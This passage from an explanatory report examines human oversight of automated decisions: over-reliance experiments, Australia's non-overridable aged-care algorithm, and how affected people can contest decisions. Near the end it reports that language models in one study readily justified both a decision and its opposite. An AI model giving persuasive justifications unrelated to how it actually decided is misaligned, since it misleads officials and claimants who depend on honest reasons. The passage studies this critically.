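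The complete prompt may be harder to obtain, because a supplier can add instructions that the office never sees, such as telling the model to recommend an investigation whenever its answer is uncertain. The office should therefore require these instructions in its contract, along with notice of every version change. The supplier's published rules for its models' behaviour are no substitute, because they don't show what this model received in this case.

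We know from the prompt in our example that the model received the tip-off note, but not whether the note affected its recommendation. To find out, the official can run the same version of the model several times with the note and several times without it. A single comparison could mislead, because the software usually picks words partly at random. Suppose the model recommends an investigation in nine of ten runs with the note and in two of ten without it. This is strong evidence that the note influenced the recommendation, whatever reason the draft gives. The official can test the street name in the same way, by replacing the confusing entry with the correct address.

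The office could also limit the model to extracting L, A and H from the file, with a quoted passage for each, and calculate the score with the benefits formula. Ordinary software can confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the file, and an official can judge whether it supports the value. The decision criteria would then be as readable as before, with the same 30 points for movers in shared households.

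But a genuine quotation can still mislead. The model might quote the line with the new street name and leave out the clerk's remark, two lines below, that it was only a spelling correction. Checking the quotation would not catch this. The official has to read the rest of the address record, and may be less likely to do so when the draft is well written.

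## Whether explanations help operators catch errors

An office can plant errors in well-written drafts to test whether its officials check the content. Operators can fail by accepting a wrong output (over-reliance) or rejecting a correct one (under-reliance).

Suppose three benefits officials each review the same 100 referrals. The facts are accurate in 80 of them. In the other 20, a corrected street name has set A to 1, and the claim would otherwise have scored below 50.

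| What the official does | Correct referrals accepted (of 80) | Wrong referrals accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the model | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every address in the file | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100 |
| Rejects every fifth referral unread | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |

The first two officials agree with the model equally often, although one of them reads nothing. Total accuracy can also mislead, because the official who accepts everything gets 80 decisions right, as would someone who caught ten of the errors but rejected ten correct referrals. The office therefore needs two rates, over-reliance and under-reliance, though neither covers faults in the training. Over-reliance is 0 per cent for the first official, 80 per cent for the second and 100 per cent for the third. Under-reliance is 0, 20 and 0 per cent respectively.

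Questionnaires about trust cannot replace the counts, since the first and the third official might both say that they trust the model. Yet much research is about what makes people accept a system. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, searched 236 articles for lessons that could apply to air-traffic control. They report that information about a system's limits and possible failures can increase acceptance and trust. But a controller may accept a system more readily after reading about its weaknesses and still be no better at noticing them.

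### Readable models and unusual apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice more mistakes when they can see how a model works. Its four experiments had 3,800 participants in total, and the hypotheses were registered in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the models were presented.

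The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to see who would correct the models' prediction. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced the apartment far too high.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were much better than the others at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, even though the model was more accurate than the participants and following it more closely would have improved their own estimates. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the wrong prediction than people who could not. The difference, estimated from the test statistics, was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a repeat with 750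 people and prices closer to the US average.

People who saw the weights of all eight facts did worst on ordinary apartments. They were also worse than the rest at guessing the model's predictions, so the additional detail had not helped them understand how the model worked.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

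w = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who first says $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a "weight of advice", w, of 0.75. This weight was about the same for the readable two-fact model and the eight-fact black box. But people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than such people had in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at the odd apartments with nothing else on the screen.

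The fourth experiment supported that explanation. When a note pointed out that an apartment had an unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared. People seem to have focused so much on the weights that they overlooked the bathrooms. In the benefits office, the note "a clerk edited this address" might therefore help an official more than the whole formula.

The participants were members of the public recruited online. In the first two experiments they received $2.50 however well they did, so they had little reason to work hard at an unusual case, whereas officials and doctors have more at stake.

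### Experiments with professionals

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians short descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw predictions from an accurate model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. One biased model was more likely to predict pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heat maps of the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

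| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without a model |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points, which may be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have had a useful effect, but the experiment rules out that they made the biased model safe to use.

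Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people follow advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm. In three Dutch experiments, participants received the same advice about teachers' contracts from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants, including the 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment, did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, 904 citizens followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more alert to discrimination.

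None of the Dutch participants received explanations, but the results matter for designing them, because an official who already suspects movers in shared flats may see a chart that highlights A and H as confirming that suspicion.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a larger study of professional overseers in 2025. About 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations that discriminated by gender, and others received ones the researchers had made fair. The overseers followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

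This result is less surprising because a single application rarely reveals discrimination. Amsterdam, too, found the bias in its welfare model only by comparing groups.

### Fluent answers from language models

Language models write explanations that are easier to read than a heat map, which may make errors harder to catch. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 308 people to answer difficult factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

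Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a similar danger among 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor could consult a language model's suggestions for six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. Because every doctor had taken the course, the experiment cannot measure how much the training helped, but it does show that a serious problem remained afterwards.

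Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people performed with AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. When the person alone was better than the AI, the combination beat both, presumably because such people could tell when to ignore the AI.

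Most of these experiments predate the language models officials now use. Their averages also measure overall performance, which can hide over-reliance, as the table of three officials shows. An explanation that prevented ten wrongful investigations but led officials to drop ten correct referrals would appear to have no effect.

### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Explanations do help in some experiments. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) think whether they help depends on effort. A person can accept an AI's output, check it or do the task alone, and will check only if that seems worth the trouble. In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money a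 right answer earned.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue from earlier experiments that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify the output, and that most explanations don't make this possible.

We can turn this account into a simple rule for the benefits office. An official will check a referral if

q × d × b > c

- q is the share of referrals the official believes to be wrong.
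- d is the chance that the check will expose a wrong referral.
- b is how many minutes of work the official thinks it is worth to catch one.
- c is how many minutes the check takes.

Suppose q is 5 per cent, d is 80 per cent and b is 60 minutes. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. If the official has to read the whole file to check the referral, which takes 20 minutes, it makes sense to accept it without checking. An explanation that names the address and links to the entry in the register might reduce the time to one minute, and the official would then do the check.

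Now suppose a language model adds three persuasive paragraphs that correct no errors but lead the official to believe that only 1 per cent of referrals are wrong. A check then seems worth only about half a minute of the official's time, so the official skips it even with the link on the screen.

This account fits most of the evidence. People could use the apartment model's weights to check its arithmetic, which was correct, but the weights didn't make it easier to work out what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom flat. The note about unusual layouts helped, because it showed them where to look. Sources let people test a language model's claims, while a fluent explanation only added more claims to test. In the driving study, the team could test the driver's explanation by moving a traffic cone. The overseers in hiring and lending would have had to compare hundreds of applications to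 check for discrimination, which nobody had asked them to do.

The clinicians' results fit this account less well. Some of the biased models' heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis, so a doctor should have been able to dismiss the prediction at a glance. Perhaps the clinicians didn't know what a misplaced heat map meant. The Dutch citizens' results are also hard to explain, since questioning advice that matched a stereotype took no more effort than questioning advice that did not. People who share the stereotype could have a lower q, but unless q is measured separately, this kind of explanation can fit almost any result.

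Buyers should therefore ask for evidence about the particular tool. *Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* (2025), a short proposal for the writers of European standards, points out that such tools are often statistical estimators that need quality assurance themselves. It proposes that providers state what a tool is for, what exactly its output means, how a deployer should act on it, and how well the tool has served its purpose in tests. A provider selling a SHAP chart as a way to find false inputs would have to report how many false inputs people found with and without it.

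Such a test needs many planted errors. If officials catch 12 of 20 false addresses with the chart and 8 of 20 without it, a gap that large would appear in about one test in five even if the chart made no difference. With 100 false addresses in each group and the same percentages caught, it would appear in about one test in 200. The office would need more planted errors if it tested only a few officials, because one unusually careful person could produce the whole difference.

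### Time, training and a second source of information

An official who handles 60 referrals in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is too little to read a 20-minute file, however good the explanation. The office can reduce the number of referrals or shorten the important checks, and it can also make officials slow down. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less, so an office that chose its software by staff preference would probably reject them.

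Training has to cover the errors that a particular system makes. The doctors' course in Pakistan was about using AI in general. For the benefits office, an hour spent reviewing 20 old referrals, half of them caused by corrected street names, might be more useful than a long course on neural networks. It would also give officials a realistic idea of q, since officials who have never seen a wrong referral have no reason to expect one.

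Officials catch errors best when they have information the model lacks. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports needed investigation. For a time, a software fault caused some scores to be calculated from false data. The workers didn't know about the fault, yet they followed the recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could form their own view of a case.

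These officials were handling real cases, so this is some of the best evidence that human oversight can catch errors, but explanations contributed little. The workers could also act on their doubts, although they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations.

iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* describes another case, involving an Australian system that enforces the conditions for unemployment payments. In 2022, a change in the law let officials decide whether to cancel a payment. Nobody added this decision to the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically, and officials did not consider whether to cancel. The error went undetected for 17 months, until outside lawyers came across it while advising on something else. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations.

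### A result that assessors could not override

Australia went further in November 2025, when it began using an algorithm that assessors had no legal power to overrule. It is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, which helps decide how much government-funded care older people receive at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into a digital form. One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The assessor still helps prepare the support plan and approves some services, but only within the limits of that result (SocialMag, *Aide à domicile*, 2026).

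Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports that aged care funding ranges from 10,731 Australian dollars a year at level 1 to 78,106 at level 8. An error of one level can cost the person assessed between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year.

According to the same article, the designers based the criteria on experts' estimates of how much support a person would need, given their answers on the form. Ideally, the designers would have recorded which services people with different needs used and whether those services led to good results, but there is no public evidence that anyone did this. The form also combines 11 assessment instruments, each with its own errors. An assessor might therefore have good reason to disagree with a result even if every answer was accurate.

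The government removed assessors' power to override results, against expert advice, because it wanted results to be consistent across thousands of people. This is a serious argument, since two assessors may treat the same person differently and the experiments give no reason to assume their overrides would mostly be right. But a system can be consistently wrong, and without overrides nobody learns which results experienced assessors would have changed.

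In February 2026, independent members of Parliament wrote to the aged care minister about their constituents' difficulties, including those with the assessment system. In the letter, *Implementation of Aged Care Reforms* (2026), they also asked when the government would respond to an earlier Senate report. By April, according to Hindustan Times, some 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment. Many did not know how their answers had led to the result, which made it hard for them to say what was wrong with it.

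In the same month, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The office had already argued in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), based on one man's complaint, that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) notes that the inquiry would cover complaints about the tool but not the tool itself, a limit critics thought absurd. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed the inquiry in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight, transparency and review.

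The government made its first concession in July. CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026) reports that the government planned to let clinical delegates refer a complex case to the department if the result did not reflect the person's needs. The delegates still could not change the result themselves.

Ombudsman Iain Anderson published his findings on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the system unreasonably. The public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and he called the tool a "technological black box". The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that had wrongly calculated people's welfare debts. One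 was for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms, and the other was for a body to audit automated decisions.

The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result. This test is demanding and useful, because a description that does not let experts reproduce results leaves out part of the decision criteria.

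In its defence, the department cited 22,000 trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations covered earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, he found that there had been no meaningful consultation on the current version.

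He recommended that the law let assessment delegates substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that this was one of ten recommendations. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to its narrower referral route. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms to report in the first half of that year.

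A Senate committee later supported the Ombudsman's main proposal. According to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, the committee's interim report in November had 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) also reports that the committee wants clinicians to be able to override the algorithms.

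Nobody yet knows how often the tool is wrong. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct, and 800 review requests do not give an error rate, because people who received too much funding had no reason to complain. The committee's proposal could help if assessors gave a written reason for each override. Independent clinicians could then reassess a random sample of cases with and without overrides, and count how many errors the assessors caught and how many they introduced.

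The existing system may also have distorted its own data. An assessor who thinks a result is too low but cannot change it has a reason to enter more severe answers until the result rises. There is no evidence of how often this happens, but a later model trained on such records would learn from exaggerated answers.

### Who takes the blame

The dispute over aged care also raised the question of who is responsible for a wrong result. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* accuses the department of forbidding assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then holding them responsible for those mistakes. The independent MP Monique Ryan said the department had "missed the point".

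The department may be right about some cases, since a false answer on the form can produce a wrong result. But the department was responsible for checking whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, and the Ombudsman found that it had not done so. If an assessor enters every answer correctly and still gets an inappropriate result, the assessor is not at fault.

In a 2022 study, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies also make it easier to justify using faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the official who had the last word. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame for a system that someone else chose and built. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this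 position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all before they introduce it, and show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification. This would move the burden of proof from the official to the agency.

Officials do sometimes catch errors, as they did in Allegheny County. Green could accept this, because his proposal would allow oversight wherever an agency has shown that it works. The Australian case is a better objection to going further and removing officials from decisions altogether. Assessors there lost the power to override the result, and with it a chance to correct mistakes, but the department still blamed them.

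The AI Act places its main duties on the provider and the deployer rather than the official, which answers part of Green's criticism. But an organisation can formally meet these duties and still discipline an official for missing an error that hardly anyone would have found in eight minutes.

Green's proposal also has a weakness, because an agency that wants an algorithm may assess its own oversight favourably. This does not always happen. Amsterdam gave up its welfare model after testing it, but few authorities would choose to test their models as closely.

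Whatever the law says about oversight, an office can keep the records needed to assign blame fairly. For each referral, it can record what the official saw, how long they had, what other information they could consult and whether they had the power to cancel it. If the official had the corrected street name on the screen, enough time and a working override, it is reasonable to ask them why the referral went ahead. If the screen showed only a score of 70, the office and its supplier should be asked instead.

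## How an affected person can contest a decision

If no official notices the mistake behind a referral, the claimant has to point it out, even though the office holds the records and the model and makes the decision.

### Two uses of the same letter

Suppose the office tells a claimant that their claim would have scored 40, too low for a referral, if they did not share a household. A claimant who accepts the referral as correct might seek recourse, which means changing the facts to get a different decision, for example by finding a flat of their own before the next claim. A claimant who already lives alone would instead contest the decision by sending the office a tenancy agreement, so that it corrects the decision to fit the existing facts.

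Researchers have developed many methods for recourse and very few for contest. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König suggest several reasons. One is that nobody had defined contestability precisely enough for technical work, and another is that decision makers have little incentive to hand over evidence against themselves. Their own definition compares three decisions:

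- The normatively correct decision depends on what the office wants to know but cannot observe. Here this is y, which is 1 if the claim contains an irregularity and 0 if it does not. The office would ideally refer only claims with y = 1.
- The epistemically correct decision is the best one the office could make from the true facts x that its model uses. If p(x) is the true share of such claims with irregularities, the office should refer the claim if p(x) > τ. The threshold τ is the risk above which the office thinks an investigation is worthwhile.
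- The actual decision uses the recorded facts x̃ and the model's estimate p̂. The office refers the claim if p̂(x̃) > τ.

If the office considers one missed irregularity as bad as four needless investigations, τ is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Assume its threshold of 50 points is meant to select claims above that risk. The office refers our claimant because the risk for movers in shared households, as estimated from its tip-off files, is 60 per cent. The true rate is 10.5 per cent, which is below τ, so the epistemically correct decision is to leave the claim alone. The normatively correct decision depends on whether this claimant's own file contains an irregularity, which nobody knows before an investigation.

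### What an explanation can prove

People often hope to contest a decision by showing that its explanation conflicts with a common-sense rule. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if the rule is correct, such a conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere near the person's case.

Suppose our claimant learns that the office would not refer an otherwise identical claim without a shared household, and argues that the office should treat the two claims alike. If that is right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the decision not to refer the other claim. The office could therefore accept the argument and refer both claims.

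A numerical example adapted from the paper shows the same thing. Each loan applicant has a value x between 0 and 1, equal to their true chance of repaying, and the bank should lend if x is at least 0.5. But its model estimates that chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

- An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and no loan. A counterfactual explanation tells them that someone at 0.26 would get one, because the estimate there is 0.52. The applicant rightly finds this inconsistent. But the bank's mistake is the loan at 0.26, and the refusal at 0.2 is correct.
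- An applicant at 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8 and a loan. LIME shows that a higher x would lower the estimate, which makes no sense. The estimates are wrong, yet everyone from 0.5 to 0.7 gets a loan and should get one.

LIME may not prove even that much, because its simple copy of the model may fit too poorly. The theorem requires the copy's average squared error to be smaller than the variance of the term that conflicts with common sense. The LIME copy of the benefits formula with equal weights misses every score by 7.5 points, so its squared error is 56.25. The address term, 25A, meets the requirement because its variance is 156.25, but the household term, 15H, has a variance of exactly 56.25 and does not. A claimant who thinks that sharing a household should lower the score therefore cannot use this theorem to prove that the model is wrong.

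The third technique, Anchors, looks for conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same decision in similar cases. An anchor might read "if the claimant moved and shares a household, refer the case". The claimant can compare it with a rule about what counts as a sufficient reason. Freiesleben and colleagues reach the same conclusion as before, but their argument is weaker here because the sound rule in their counterexample does not cover the applicant who invokes it. If a correct rule does cover the claimant and the office decided the other way, the claimant can prove the decision wrong from the rule alone, without the anchor.

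All of this concerns attempts to show that the model is wrong. A claimant can still use an explanation to find out which record to check, and then use the tenancy agreement as proof.

### A wrong record

If the claimant lives alone, the correct values are L = 1, A = 1 and H = 0, and the score is 10 + 20 + 10 = 40. The office should cancel the referral. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision like this referral is epistemically incorrect if the model is epistemically correct. The benefits model is not, but the office can hardly raise this objection, because it would be arguing that nobody should rely on its scores.

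To make this case, the claimant must know which facts the office recorded and what the model would output given the correct ones. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if" access, which lets people run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. Without this access, a claimant might focus only on proving that the income reports were on time, even though that would not cancel the referral.

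An office may worry that people will use this access to learn which false answers to give. A limit on queries could reduce that risk in a large model, but eight queries are enough to work out the whole benefits formula. The office could instead let claimants change only facts for which they submit evidence. Some facts are hard to prove, though. A tenancy agreement in one name, for example, does not show that nobody else has moved in. The office would have to say in advance what evidence it accepts.

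### Models that disagree

A second claimant reports on time, has recently moved and shares a household. Every fact in the record is correct, and the score is exactly 50. But the office might easily have had a different model, because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the office trains 20 models on the same files and varies only these choices. All 20 do about equally well on test files, so they belong to the same Rashomon set. For this claimant, 13 of them recommend a referral and 7 do not.

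We don't know the epistemically correct decision, but there are only two possibilities. If it is to refer, 7 of the 20 models are wrong. If it is not to refer, 13 are wrong. The lower figure gives the bound that Freiesleben and colleagues derive:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(13/20, 7/20) = 0.35

The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The claimant's record contains no errors.
- The model in use is a random draw from the same process as the others, so the office has no good reason to think it better.
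- The chance in the formula is an average over everything the process could produce. Estimating it from 20 models requires that these are independent random draws, and that nobody chose them with this claimant in mind.

The theorem describes the training process before anyone knows which model will come out of it, so it does not establish that this claimant's referral has a 35 per cent chance of being wrong. The office now uses a model that refers the claimant, and whether that referral is right depends on the correct decision, which remains unknown. The office could also reply that most of the models would also refer the claimant.

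Twenty models also give only a rough estimate. If the office trained thousands, the share that would not refer the claimant could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 57 per cent.

Freiesleben and colleagues do not say how much disagreement should overturn a decision. A fair rule might be that an official reads the whole file whenever more than two of the 20 models disagree with the rest. The office would have to adopt this rule before it saw any cases. Otherwise, it could set the limit just above the disagreement in any case it wanted to win.

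When all the models agree, the bound is 0, even if they are all wrong. All 20 models might well recommend referring our first claimant, who scores 70. But they all learned from the same tip-off files, so they would all overestimate the risk for movers in shared households. Disagreement between models reveals arbitrary choices in training, but not errors that every model has learned.

### A fact the model never sees

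The first claimant may have a case even if the record is correct and the models agree. Suppose the tax office checked the household's income last month and found nothing wrong, but the benefits model has no input for this check. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact "overruling evidence" if considering it would have changed the benefits office's decision. For example, the benefits office may believe that 60 per cent of movers in shared households have irregularities. If only 5 per cent of those who have just passed a tax check do, this claimant's risk is well below the threshold of 0.2.

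Nobody can look up that 5 per cent, because the old investigation files do not record tax checks. The claimant has to argue that the check makes an irregularity much less likely, and an official has to judge the argument without help from the model. Claimants who can explain their circumstances well or who have a lawyer will have an advantage.

Freiesleben and colleagues defend this kind of challenge with the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that if the office knows the true probabilities with and without the new fact, considering that fact cannot increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. However, the proof works only if τ is one half, because it counts every wrong decision equally.

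At a threshold of 0.2, a new fact can increase the number of wrong decisions. For example, if 1,000 claims each have a 15 per cent risk of irregularity, the office refers none of them and misses 150 irregularities. If a new fact then divides them into 500 claims with a risk of 25 per cent and 500 with a risk of 5 per cent, the office refers the first 500, of which 375 contain no irregularity, and misses 25 irregularities among the rest. Its wrong decisions rise from 150 to 400. But the office counts each missed irregularity four times, so its weighted total of errors falls from 600 to 475. The result is better by the office's own standard, even though 375 more people have been investigated needlessly.

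### Whose standards?

The framework lets an affected person hold the office to its own aims, which is useful because people settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court. An office that says it wants to find irregularities will struggle to defend a referral that its own model would not have made if it had been given the correct address.

But it does not help a claimant who thinks the aim or the threshold is unfair. If the office decided that one missed irregularity was as bad as 20 needless investigations, the threshold τ would fall to about 0.05, and movers in shared households would exceed it even at their true rate. Their referrals would then be epistemically correct. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but deliberately leave such challenges to research on fairness.

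They also treat biased data as part of that ethical debate, which concedes too much. The tip-offs are an epistemic problem because they make the model overestimate a risk that the office wants to know. A random review of unchecked claims would show that the model's estimate was wrong for our claimant and everyone like them. The list of evidence covers only wrong records, disagreements between models and new facts about one person, so it needs a fourth entry for faults in the training method. One claimant can rarely demonstrate such faults alone.

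The framework also assumes that the office wants to make the correct decision. An office with a target for the number of investigations might not welcome evidence such as a tenancy agreement. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the two sides' interests often conflict, and leave open who should then provide the evidence or mediate.

They argue that the EU's data protection law already gives people rights to most of this evidence. The right to express a point of view would let a claimant submit the tax check, and a broad reading of the right to an explanation would include what-if access and evidence of disagreement between models. The ruling in C-203/22 partly supports what-if access, because it suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. The argument about disagreement between models is more speculative, and training the extra models would cost the office money.

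### Justification instead of explanation

Some legal scholars would start an explanation from the law instead of the model. Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score to a court that relies on an expert. Polish judges rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but they may not just write that the expert has decided the case. They have to set out the facts, the legal provisions and the argument that connects them, and Górski expects the same of a bank. He adds that nobody asks a judge for a record of firing neurons, although many technical explanations offer something similar. He also cites studies in which lawyers who saw such explanations did not know how to interpret them.

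A justification from the benefits office would name the law that allows it to investigate, the facts it relied on and the reason those facts justify suspicion. The claimant could then object that the law does not treat a shared flat as a reason for suspicion. The framework of Freiesleben and colleagues would not support this objection, because the objection challenges the office's standards.

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, want explanations to take the form of arguments that people can defeat. They describe a method that represents a past case as three rules, one for each side and one that determines which of them prevails. The office's rule might be to refer movers in shared households. The claimant's rule might be not to refer anyone whose income another authority has just checked. If the third rule puts the claimant's first, the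 claimant knows to prove that another authority has just checked their income. Prajescu and Confalonieri also describe "semi-factual" explanations, which name facts that made no difference, such as the late reports in our example.

This approach suits the law better than a list of Shapley values, but Prajescu and Confalonieri say that researchers still have to test it in courts. The rules must also match what the model did. The language models in Veldanda's study readily justified both a decision and its opposite, so a convincing legal argument doesn't show why the model made its decision. Górski is right that the claimant needs legal reasons, but someone still has to check them against the decision criteria.

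### What people are told

None of this evidence helps a person who does not know that a computer was involved. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* describes an October 2025 review of the websites of 23 Australian federal agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked whether a member of the public could find out, with fairly simple searches, if each agency did so.

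In the information they must publish, four agencies disclosed that they used automated decision-making but did not clearly explain how. Nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. The reviewers found no agency that had published a policy on automated decision-making.

These figures may overstate the secrecy, because some agencies that are allowed to automate decisions might not do so. The reviewers looked for outside evidence, such as news articles, but did not ask the agencies themselves. They concluded that two of the agencies that had disclosed nothing were probably automating decisions. They could not tell whether the other 17 were, and a citizen with a refusal letter could not have told either.

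According to OAIC, Australian law also protects people from disadvantage under an unpublished rule if they could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had they known about the rule. This might help someone challenge a hidden criterion, but they would first have to discover it. Mondaq reports that new privacy rules are due to start on 10 December 2026, requiring organisations to state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially shapes, decisions with significant effects on people, and what types of personal information are involved. Our claimant could learn from such a general policy that the office uses address data, but not that it had recorded a move.

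### Experiments with citizens

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. People understood it better if they could change an applicant's details and watch the result, or if the screen showed the algorithm's inner workings. The interactive version helped more but took longer. Better understanding did not change how much people trusted the algorithm. The gains in understanding are encouraging for what-if access, although the participants had no decision of their own to contest.

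Researchers have also tested whether people find a process fair. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people scenarios about loan applications. Explanations improved their ratings of the information they received, and a chance to contest the decision improved their ratings of the procedure. They found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) compared several styles of explanation and found that the style mattered mainly when the same person saw more than one. People then objected most to explanations that compared them with a similar past case.

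People's ratings of a decision process are weak evidence of whether the decision was right. Ruotong Wang and colleagues (2020) found that people considered an algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour. The outcome affected their ratings more than learning that the algorithm was very biased against certain groups. An applicant who wrongly benefits from a decision may therefore be quite satisfied with the process.

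Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against a social media platform's decisions to remove content, and none improved people's sense of fairness, accountability, trust or control compared with having no appeal. This seems to conflict with the loan study, but people may expect less from an appeal to a platform they already distrust. In a study by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022), people preferred a quick human review in which they could take part.

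None of these experiments measured whether an explanation helped anyone win an appeal. An office could test this by randomly varying its letters and having independent officials recheck every file. The recheck would show which claimants had a good case, and the office could count how many of them appealed and succeeded with each letter. A letter that persuaded more people without a good case to appeal would only lengthen the queue for appeals.

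### Four challenges in court

In each case below, people challenged a system that affected many of them. In the three American cases, lawyers could use the court's powers to obtain information.

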